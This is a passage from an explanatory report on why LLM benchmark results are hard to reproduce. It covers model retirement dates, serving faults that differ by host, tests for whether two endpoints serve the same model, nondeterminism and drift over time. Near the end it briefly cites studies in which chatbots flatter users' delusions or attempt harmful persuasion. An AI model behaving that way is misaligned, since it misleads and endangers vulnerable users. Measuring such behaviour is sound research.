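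Neither of those two lists is fully reliable. The November catalogue still included Llama 3.1 405B, which reached EOL on 7 July according to AWS's own table. The table has no entry for Nova Premier, which Suresh Babu and Indukuri had used in July. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* gives the model's EOL date as 14 September. An earlier version of AWS's *Model lifecycle* left out every model past its EOL date, so these pages are not a complete archive. The better check is the GetFoundationModel call, which returns a model's current state in the caller's region.

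If AWS keeps to six months' notice, it cannot retire any of the seven models listed as open before early May 2027, because none was Legacy at the start of November. New customers have no such protection. The guaranteed minimum period for Haiku 4.5 ended on 16 October, and AWS could close the model to them on any day.

All three lost models are open-weight, so a newcomer could download them, unlike the three closed models. Devstral's 123 billion parameters take up about 246 gigabytes at two bytes each, so running it requires several data-centre GPUs. Using another host would make this a replication rather than a rerun, but it could still test whether Devstral clears Chris and whether Llama 3.3 70B raises false alarms about most innocent employees.

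A newcomer could also extend the table further than Flynt could, because by November Bedrock carried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. The catalogue listed only Gemma models from Google, which supports the earlier inference that Gemini is still missing.

### Developers' dates and platforms' dates

According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding, but can shut down a preview model with about two weeks' notice. *Deprecations* adds that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*, and publishes for most current models a date before which it will not retire them. Both companies call a model "legacy" when it no longer receives updates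 but has no retirement date yet, and "deprecated" once it has one. Bedrock's Legacy therefore corresponds to their "deprecated".

Even dated model snapshots are available only for a limited time. OpenAI retired gpt-4-0314, the version named in clembench, on 26 March 2026, about three years after the date in its name. It is due to retire the first GPT-5 snapshot, dated August 2025, on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

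Claude is also available on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but access ends on different schedules. Anthropic's end dates apply on Microsoft Foundry because Anthropic runs the service there. Google Cloud has two versions of the service. Anthropic's dates apply to the one it manages, and Google sets the dates for the other. Anthropic's dates also apply to Claude Platform on AWS but not to Bedrock, so readers can't tell from "Claude on AWS" when access will end.

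Bedrock has generally kept Claude models longer than Anthropic has.

| Model | Retirement on Anthropic's own API | EOL on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September to 27 November 2026, by region |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 |

Sonnet 4.5 became Legacy on Bedrock on 8 October, which closed it to new customers there, and Anthropic retired it on its own API on 30 November. Since then, only existing Bedrock customers have been able to call it on either service. This leaves sceptical outsiders who are new to Bedrock unable to rerun the Sonnet 4.5 part of Suresh Babu and Indukuri's study, which existing customers can do until April.

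Other platforms remove models much sooner than their developers do. T-Systems, a German company, lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 on its platform in *Scheduled for Retirement*, but Anthropic does not plan to retire the model before 24 July 2027. Hosted services also remove open-weight models early. Snowflake, a data company with its own AI service, gives 30 June 2026 as the removal date for Llama 4 Maverick in *Cortex model deprecations for June 2026*, nine months before the model's end of life on Bedrock.

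Reserved capacity does not always keep a model available. Databricks, a data company whose platform is available on Microsoft's cloud, recommends it to customers who need one model version for a long time. This recommendation is in the *Generative AI models maintenance policy* in Microsoft's documentation. The same policy lists 26 March 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 3 Pro on reserved capacity.

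### The end of OpenAI's Evals platform

Companies retire evaluation tools as well as models. OpenAI's Evals platform let customers define tests, run them and grade the answers on OpenAI's servers. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the platform. Existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API were to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI published a guide for moving tests to Promptfoo, a separate evaluation program.

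A team that had kept its questions, grading rules and results only on that platform had just under six months to copy them. If it missed the deadline, it would lose what it needed to re-analyze the results or rerun the evaluation, even if the tested model was still available. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompts for removal on the same day. These let a program refer to a stored prompt instead of including the text in its code. After the removal, a harness published in that form could no longer retrieve the exact words the model received. Flynt's harness and data are public files, so these shutdowns do not affect them.

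### Limits on models that are still live

Some models are open only to customers whom the developer or platform has approved. OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, through Bedrock. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026), customers must enrol and wait for approval to use the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber in GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for US government work. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 on Bedrock in what it calls limited availability. An outsider cannot tell from a lifecycle table whether an application for one of these models would succeed.

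Location also limits which models researchers can use if they must keep their data in one region. In late November, Anthropic listed US and worldwide routing for Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock's main interface, but no European or Japanese option. AWS's *GPT-5.5* lists only US and worldwide options for that model. A hospital that must keep patient notes in the EU could use Claude Opus 4.6 with the "eu." prefix, but it could not repeat the Texas study with GPT-5.5. For recent Claude models, guaranteed routing within a region costs 10% more than worldwide routing.

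Even a complete identifier does not always show where a request will run. Flynt's harness uses the Converse API, and for Haiku 4.5 Converse accepts only identifiers that allow routing across regions. With the "us." prefix, a request sent from Virginia may run in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. The "eu." prefix covers six regions for a caller in Frankfurt and seven for a caller in London. The worldwide prefix covers regions in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia Pacific. Another Bedrock interface keeps Haiku in one region, but it does not support Converse, so fixing the location would mean changing the harness.

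Bedrock's main interface serves Qwen3-Coder-Next only from Virginia, London and Sydney, with no cross-region option for the model. AWS's Legacy table lists Llama 4 Maverick only in four US regions. Virginia is the only region listed for both models, so someone who ran the harness from Oregon might get an error for Qwen and wrongly conclude that Bedrock had retired it.

AWS may also adjust an account's default usage limits according to region, payment history and any sign of fraud. This hardly matters for OrgForge-IT, which makes few requests per model, but it can matter for a study as large as Ovcharov's, which ran into a quota. Each model card also links to separate licence and usage terms, so a study of ten models from six developers has several sets of terms to meet.

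Some accounts appear to have no access to models that Bedrock lists as available. On the AWS re:Post page *anthropic claude in amazon bedrock*, a customer reported being unable to call any Claude model newer than Opus 4.6, although Bedrock's own check showed full availability. Another customer received an error that GPT-5.6 Luna was not available for the account. These are individual complaints, and the customers' own settings may be the cause, but they are still a good reason to send a test request before planning a rerun around the listed models.

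### What "Active" leaves open

These records cover only permission and dates, not whether a model still gives the answers it gave when a study ran. AWS defines an Active model as one whose developer "is actively working on this version", which does not rule out changes to it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe legacy models as no longer receiving updates, which implies that models may receive updates before they become legacy. These descriptions leave open whether an update can change the weights or only the software around them.

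The Haiku 4.5 service on Bedrock has visibly changed under the same name. AWS launched the model in October 2025, and its identifier still carries a date from that month. The model card now lists compaction, which condenses long histories, under a version label dated 4 September 2026. A caller who leaves compaction off may get exactly the same answers as before, or AWS may have changed other parts of the serving software in the same months. The lifecycle entry would read "Active" in either case.

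The rules for requests can also change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for all models in the API version dated 21 October 2026. In that version, a request with temperature 0, the setting Flynt used throughout, returns an error even if the model is fully available. Earlier API versions still accept the setting for models older than Claude 4.7. Researchers who repeat such a study on Anthropic's own service therefore have to record the API version along with the model identifier.

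## Experiments that send the same test to one model on several hosts

A platform's records show when researchers can call a model, but not how well the platform serves it. To measure that, several groups have sent the same questions to one model on different hosts, using the same harness. The weights should be identical on every host, so a gap in scores larger than run-to-run noise must come from the serving setup, the route the requests took, or a host that isn't running the model it names.

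Researchers can also run their own copy of an open-weight model at the developer's recommended settings and measure each host against it. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. They can compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own API, but if the scores differ, they can't tell which endpoint is at fault, and if the scores agree, both endpoints may have the same fault. Most of the public evidence is therefore about open-weight models.

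### GLM-4.6 on 15 hosts

Epoch AI compared the scores of several open-weight models, including Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, across hosts. It ran the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond four times on each host and averaged the scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Chance can't explain a gap of about 40 points, because with 792 answers per host, run-to-run noise gives each score a standard error of less than two points.

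Much of the gap may still have little to do with how well the model reasons. When a request failed, Epoch AI's harness retried it up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Under that rule, a model that would otherwise score 80% scores 40% if its host never answers half the questions. Epoch AI lists Mancer among the hosts that rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, and both Mancer and AtlasCloud among those that returned empty or cut-off replies. Epoch AI chose the rule to measure the problems that hosts cause. For the scores on its public benchmarking site, it normally repeats requests until no errors remain.

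The route mattered as well as the host. Fireworks was near the top when Epoch AI called it directly, but when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, it returned rate-limit errors and incomplete replies. (OpenRouter paid for the requests on its own service, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

Rate-limit errors are easy to spot in a log, but other faults look like ordinary wrong answers. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off below their advertised output limits, even when the request set a higher limit, so the final answer could be missing. A few replies ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

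Scores varied by host for every model Epoch AI tested, but hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says that bugs are common when a model is released and that hosts fix them over time. Evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when hosts may not have fixed these bugs yet. If they compare old and new models on one platform, the newest model is the most likely to lose points because of a serving bug.

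### gpt-oss-120b and an ignored setting

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the services that host them, tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts. It ran the 2025 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition, 32 times on each host, requesting high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores from the first published chart and from a second one published five days later.

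| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Azure's low score came from its serving software rather than the model's weights. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, the public serving engine, which handled every request at medium effort regardless of the reasoning-effort setting. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's median rose from 24 correct answers to 28, level with the best hosts. Azure had accepted the requests and returned plausible answers, so a researcher who used only Azure would have had no error message to investigate.

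Willison found no explanation for Amazon's low score on Bedrock, and in the second chart Amazon was last, one question lower than before. Epoch AI later found that gpt-oss on Bedrock performed the same at all three reasoning levels, which resembles the fault on Azure. But Epoch AI traced this to the way OpenRouter passed on the reasoning setting, so the two low results may have different causes.

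CompactifAI compresses models to make them faster and cheaper. Its press release had said the compressed versions "retain original accuracy". On this test, its version of gpt-oss-120b got 11 of 30 questions right.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) began making this kind of comparison regularly on 4 August, when it launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index. The index measures how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each endpoint preserves, compared with a copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself.

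The test suite, described in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, has three equally weighted parts. The first is 500 tasks in which the model must call software tools correctly, run three times. The second is 250 hard academic questions, run ten times, and the third is 25 questions about long documents of around 100,000 tokens, run 25 times. If an endpoint's accuracy on test *i* is aᵢ and the reference copy's is rᵢ, the index is

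100 × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) / 3.

An endpoint that matches the reference on tools and reasoning but scores 0.45 on long documents, where the reference scores 0.60, gets 100 × (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 92. Dividing each score by the reference score puts easy and hard tests on one scale. The separate scores are still useful because an overall 92 could also come from a small loss on all three tests, which would suggest a different fault. For example, cut-off input tends to lower the long-document score, while badly formatted tool calls lower the tool score.

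Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, published on 9 November 2026, has the latest results. Of 103 endpoints for six models, 24 scored below the reference by more than the 95% confidence interval allows. If every endpoint had matched its reference, about 2.5% of them, or two or three, would have scored that low by chance. Roughly 20 of the shortfalls, or about one endpoint in five, are therefore probably real.

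The other 79 endpoints may still have lost some accuracy. The interval on the overall score averages ±4.3 points, so an endpoint that has lost 3% of the model's accuracy would usually count as matching. The index also uses the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that each endpoint supports, so a low score can reflect either a product restriction or a bug. The difference may not matter to a customer choosing a host, but an evaluator needs to know which it is, because the host may soon fix a bug.

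A good reference takes some effort to build. For Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, Artificial Analysis used 16 GPUs and had to apply a fix to the software that reads the model's tool calls. Without the fix, the reference might have scored too low and made faulty hosts look correct. Artificial Analysis publishes the serving software and main settings for each reference, and the exact revision of the weights for three of the six models, so someone with similar hardware could check much of its work. It can't build a reference for Claude or GPT-6 Astra because it can't download their weights.

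### Three bugs in the service behind Claude

Only the developer can run such a check on a closed model. Anthropic did so publicly in September 2025, after users complained for weeks about worse answers from Claude. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

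| Bug | Models | Anthropic's own service | Bedrock | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, from 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% at the peak | 0.18% of requests at the peak | under 0.0004% of requests |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | affected | not affected | not affected |
| Likeliest token dropped, from late August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | affected | not affected | not affected |

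The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take a million tokens of input. The bug was minor until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests. The 16% figure is for the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

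In the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, about 32 of the 198 questions in a GPQA-Diamond run would have gone to the wrong servers. If all of those answers had been wrong, a score of 80% would have fallen to 67%. The actual drop would surely have been smaller, since a misrouted request could still get a correct answer. On Bedrock, even at the peak, most runs would have had no misrouted questions. An agent that sends dozens of requests per task was more exposed, because sticky routing could keep sending a task's requests to the wrong servers.

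The second bug came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese character, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug lasted until 28 August for the two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

In the third, the serving software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Before choosing a token at random, the software usually keeps only the most probable ones, enough for their probabilities to add up to, say, 0.99. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability, and the most probable token could be left out. Anthropic had worked around a related problem at temperature 0 in December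 2024. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method. It later switched to an exact method.

Anthropic's evaluations did not catch these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token in a long answer may not change the final result. With the third bug, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, which to an outsider looks like run-to-run noise. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints didn't point to a single cause because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic says it has since built more sensitive evaluations and will run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

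The public notices were incomplete too. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the company's own apps and API as affected but not Bedrock, although a tiny share of Bedrock's Sonnet 4 requests had gone to the wrong servers. A researcher using Bedrock had no way to learn of this at the time. According to Anthropic, Bedrock was the last platform to get the complete routing fix, on 18 September, two days after Vertex AI.

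Anthropic was reporting its own mistakes, and outsiders can't check the percentages, but it had little reason to exaggerate them. For several weeks, Claude on Bedrock was closer to what Anthropic intended than Claude on Anthropic's API. This is evidence against assuming that a developer's own API is the best standard for its model.

Faults can also occur only in the tools around a model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a new round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and said the API had been unaffected. A benchmark that used Claude Code as its harness might have shown a decline that month that would not have appeared if it had called the same model directly.

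### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A benchmark scores each reply only as right or wrong. A statistical test can instead use the full text to check whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for endpoints. It requires only samples of the model's replies, not access to its internals.

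The test rests on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let P be the reference's distribution of replies and Q the endpoint's, and let k(a, b) measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are. Then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent replies from P, y and y′ are independent replies from Q, and E is the average over all such pairs. In words, we take the average similarity between two reference replies, add the average similarity between two endpoint replies, and subtract twice the average similarity between a reference reply and an endpoint reply. If both sources are the same, mixed pairs are as similar as the others and the result is zero.

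Suppose a prompt has a yes-or-no answer, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 70%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two endpoint replies with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and one reply from each with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. For longer replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character.

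Even samples from identical sources differ a little by chance. One way to allow for this is to pool the replies, shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" many times, and recalculate the MMD after each shuffle. If the MMD with the original labels is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the test rejects the idea that the two sources are the same.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each, or 250 replies per source. The test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power (detection rate) of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) It was much weaker at telling full precision from 16-bit precision. When it compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap between different models, except for close relatives such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions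 of Llama 3.1, where its power was 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. To be cautious, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say that no tested company saw the results before publication.

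A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a coding task, the MMD between hosts explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. Some flagged endpoints were still very different from the original, such as Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, which was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, since its samples were less varied than the originals, which changed sampling settings could cause. A modified endpoint can also pass, as Together.ai's did even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization.

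Dishonest hosts are harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines a host that advertises one model and secretly answers with a cheaper one, sometimes for only a random share of requests. In its experiments with smaller models, the MMD test's power to detect quantization stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, about what would be expected by chance with a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model on reputable hosts, because their serving software differed. A positive result may therefore mean only that two hosts use different serving software.

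The formula shows why partial substitution is hard to detect. If a host sends a share q of its requests to another model R, its replies come from the mixture (1 − q)P + qR, and the MMD from the reference is q² times the MMD between P and R. Diverting one request in ten therefore produces a hundredth of the distance that a complete swap would. The same applies to accidental faults. If 0.18% of requests are misrouted, as on Bedrock in August 2025, the distance is about 300,000 times smaller than for a complete swap, which is too small to detect with any affordable sample.

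*DiFR* (2025) describes a more recent test, the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, which takes one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then checks where the endpoint's reply ranks among the local ones. If the two sources are the same, all ranks should be equally common. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an agent picks in a set of standard situations. Two choices count as similar only if both the situation and the tool are the same, so the comparison ignores wording.

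The rank-based test needs the model's own probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The MMD test needs only samples, and Gao and colleagues ran it on five closed OpenAI models to measure how much they differed. Someone with two accounts could use it to compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's API. Ovcharov made a similar comparison of the two hosts, but the runs were three months apart. Sending the requests to both hosts on the same day would remove that problem, but if the answers differed, the test wouldn't show which host was at fault.

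### Serving faults in a single-platform ranking

Calling every model through one platform removes some of the faults that Epoch AI met, such as those caused by OpenRouter passing requests on to another company. But the fault on Azure in August 2025 was in the serving software, not the request format, and it affected one model's reasoning setting. Even on a single platform, a fault like that can lower one model's score in a table and leave the others correct.

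If a researcher had ranked models on the AIME through Bedrock that month, gpt-oss-120b would have scored 80% to 83%, going by Artificial Analysis's charts, although six other hosts were getting 93% from the same weights. Another model that Bedrock served correctly and that scored 87% would have wrongly ranked above it. Averaging more runs would only have made the result look more precise, because every run would have had the same fault. A colleague who reran the study on Bedrock might have got the same wrong ranking.

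A researcher can find some faults without leaving the platform. Empty replies and answers that stop mid-sentence are visible in the raw outputs, and identical scores at low, medium and high reasoning effort suggest that the setting isn't reaching the model. But to find a fault that makes answers slightly worse while leaving them complete and plausible, the researcher needs a second host or a reference copy.

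Using each developer's own API instead would not have avoided the problem. In late August 2025, a study that did so would have compared an impaired Sonnet 4 with rival models that those bugs did not affect. A study run through Bedrock would have been almost unaffected, and neither researcher would have known about the difference.

Each score in OrgForge-IT comes from a single endpoint, so we can't tell from Flynt's data whether Llama 3.3 70B's many false alarms came from the model or from the way Bedrock serves it. Gao and colleagues flagged three of Bedrock's older Llama endpoints, which is a reason to check this one but not evidence about it. Anyone with enough hardware can still check by running Llama 3.3 elsewhere. A closed model can be checked this way only while at least two hosts offer it. Now that Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own API, nobody can compare Bedrock's version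 with Anthropic's.

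## Experiments that repeat the same test on one endpoint over time

Researchers send the same test to one endpoint on different dates to find out whether it has changed since someone published a score for it. Comparing hosts on the same day can reveal a serving fault, but it can't show this kind of change. Run-to-run noise makes scores differ a little even if the endpoint hasn't changed, so researchers have to measure that noise and then look for larger differences.

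### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Identical requests at temperature 0 can get different answers because the tokens' scores vary slightly between requests. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

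Thinking Machines Lab argues that results vary between identical runs because of batching. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a caller can neither see nor control. A common alternative explanation is that the many cores of a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab considers this mostly wrong, since multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on one GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

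These tiny rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially affected, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer. It also reports that the number and version of the GPUs affect the output.

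Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations responsible so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the rewritten operations are slower. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of two rewritten versions. The serving engine SGLang has adopted the same approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), so people who run an open-weight model themselves can now get repeatable output. A host could also stop grouping requests, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces how much work a server can do. Callers of a closed model can't make either change themselves, and the host has a commercial reason not to make them.

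### How far scores move between runs

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much benchmark scores vary between identical runs. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. The size of the gap depended on the task, as the results for GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt show.

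| Task (questions) | Median accuracy | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions (250) | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| European history (165) | 81.5% | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting (282) | 74.5% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics (100) | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o answered 88% of the mathematics questions correctly at least once but only 44% correctly every time, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck for nearly half of them. Llama 3 8B, called through an API, gave the same answer in all ten runs on 22% of these questions. When Atil and colleagues ran that model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. This fits the batching explanation, though they could only speculate about what the commercial hosts were doing.

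Longer replies were less stable, which may be why Ovcharov saw so little noise with the Ukrainian exam, where the models only had to return a letter. Noise measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to noise on another. Average scores can also stay steady while individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5, which does not let users set a temperature, wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. About 96% of the cases were valid each time, but the number of valid cases changed for ten of the requirements.

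### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) made drift widely known. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including mathematics, writing code, a medical licensing exam, opinion surveys and questions that a model should refuse to answer. They used the same prompts and a temperature of 0.1 for both versions. The two mathematics tests gave the following accuracies.

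| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| How many happy numbers are in this interval? (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Between March and June, GPT-4 changed its answer to 67.6% of the happy-number questions. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as 13 does (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues also asked one version the same questions twice and got different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Noise therefore can't explain changes as large as the one between March and June.

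The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, although neither can tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the table above shows the revised results. These support the objection for the June version of GPT-4, which called about 99% of all the numbers composite and so was right about nearly every composite number but only 2.4% of the primes. The March version classified most numbers of both kinds correctly, so it was not simply guessing.

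The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but in June it usually replied with a single word, and its average reply fell from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the March version's advantage came from following the instruction. The June version might have done better with a different prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar criticism of the code test, which counted an answer as correct only if the whole reply ran as a program. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code. A person would delete the marks, but the harness ran the reply with them included and recorded a failure. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute the problem to formatting mistakes, so the test is evidence of a change in format but little evidence of a change in programming skill.

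The study shows that replies to a fixed set of prompts can change enough to reverse a ranking. On the prime-number test, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 34 points in March and trailed it by 25 in June. The study doesn't show that GPT-4 became less capable, though many readers concluded that it did.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had released under separate dates, so their study also doesn't show that a fixed snapshot changed silently. Anyone who kept calling the March snapshot in June should still have got the March behaviour. The people at risk were those who called an alias that moved from one version to the next, or who wrote only "GPT-4" in their papers. OpenAI has since retired the March snapshot of GPT-4, so nobody can rerun that half of the study, but Chen and colleagues published all the prompts and replies for re-analysis.

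Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in a similar way during another project. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. While the researchers were designing the test, the Gemini endpoints on Vertex AI changed twice, as Google replaced preview versions from March and May 2025 with a final one in June. In some of the most harmful categories, the final version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. The versions again had separate dates, but Google withdrew the old ones as it released the new, so a slow project could lose its original endpoint before publication.

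### Opposite results from one alias

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The design came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, which had been run on gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint in early October and compared results on the 14 opening prompts that both studies used.

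In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, but in October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. The human graders of the October conversations also scored helpful behaviour higher, at an average of 5.05 per turn, compared with 1.95 for harmful behaviour.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in set-up could have contributed. But both teams also tested the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and its results were about the same in August and October. A change in the harness or the grading would probably have affected both models, so a change in the GPT-5 endpoint is the most likely explanation.

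Kirgis and colleagues present this as a reversal within one API endpoint, and the endpoint's name did stay the same. But according to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using, so the name did not guarantee a fixed model. The result shows how much the behavior behind an alias can change in two months. A paper that reported the August score under that name alone would have misled readers in October about how the model behaved.

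### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

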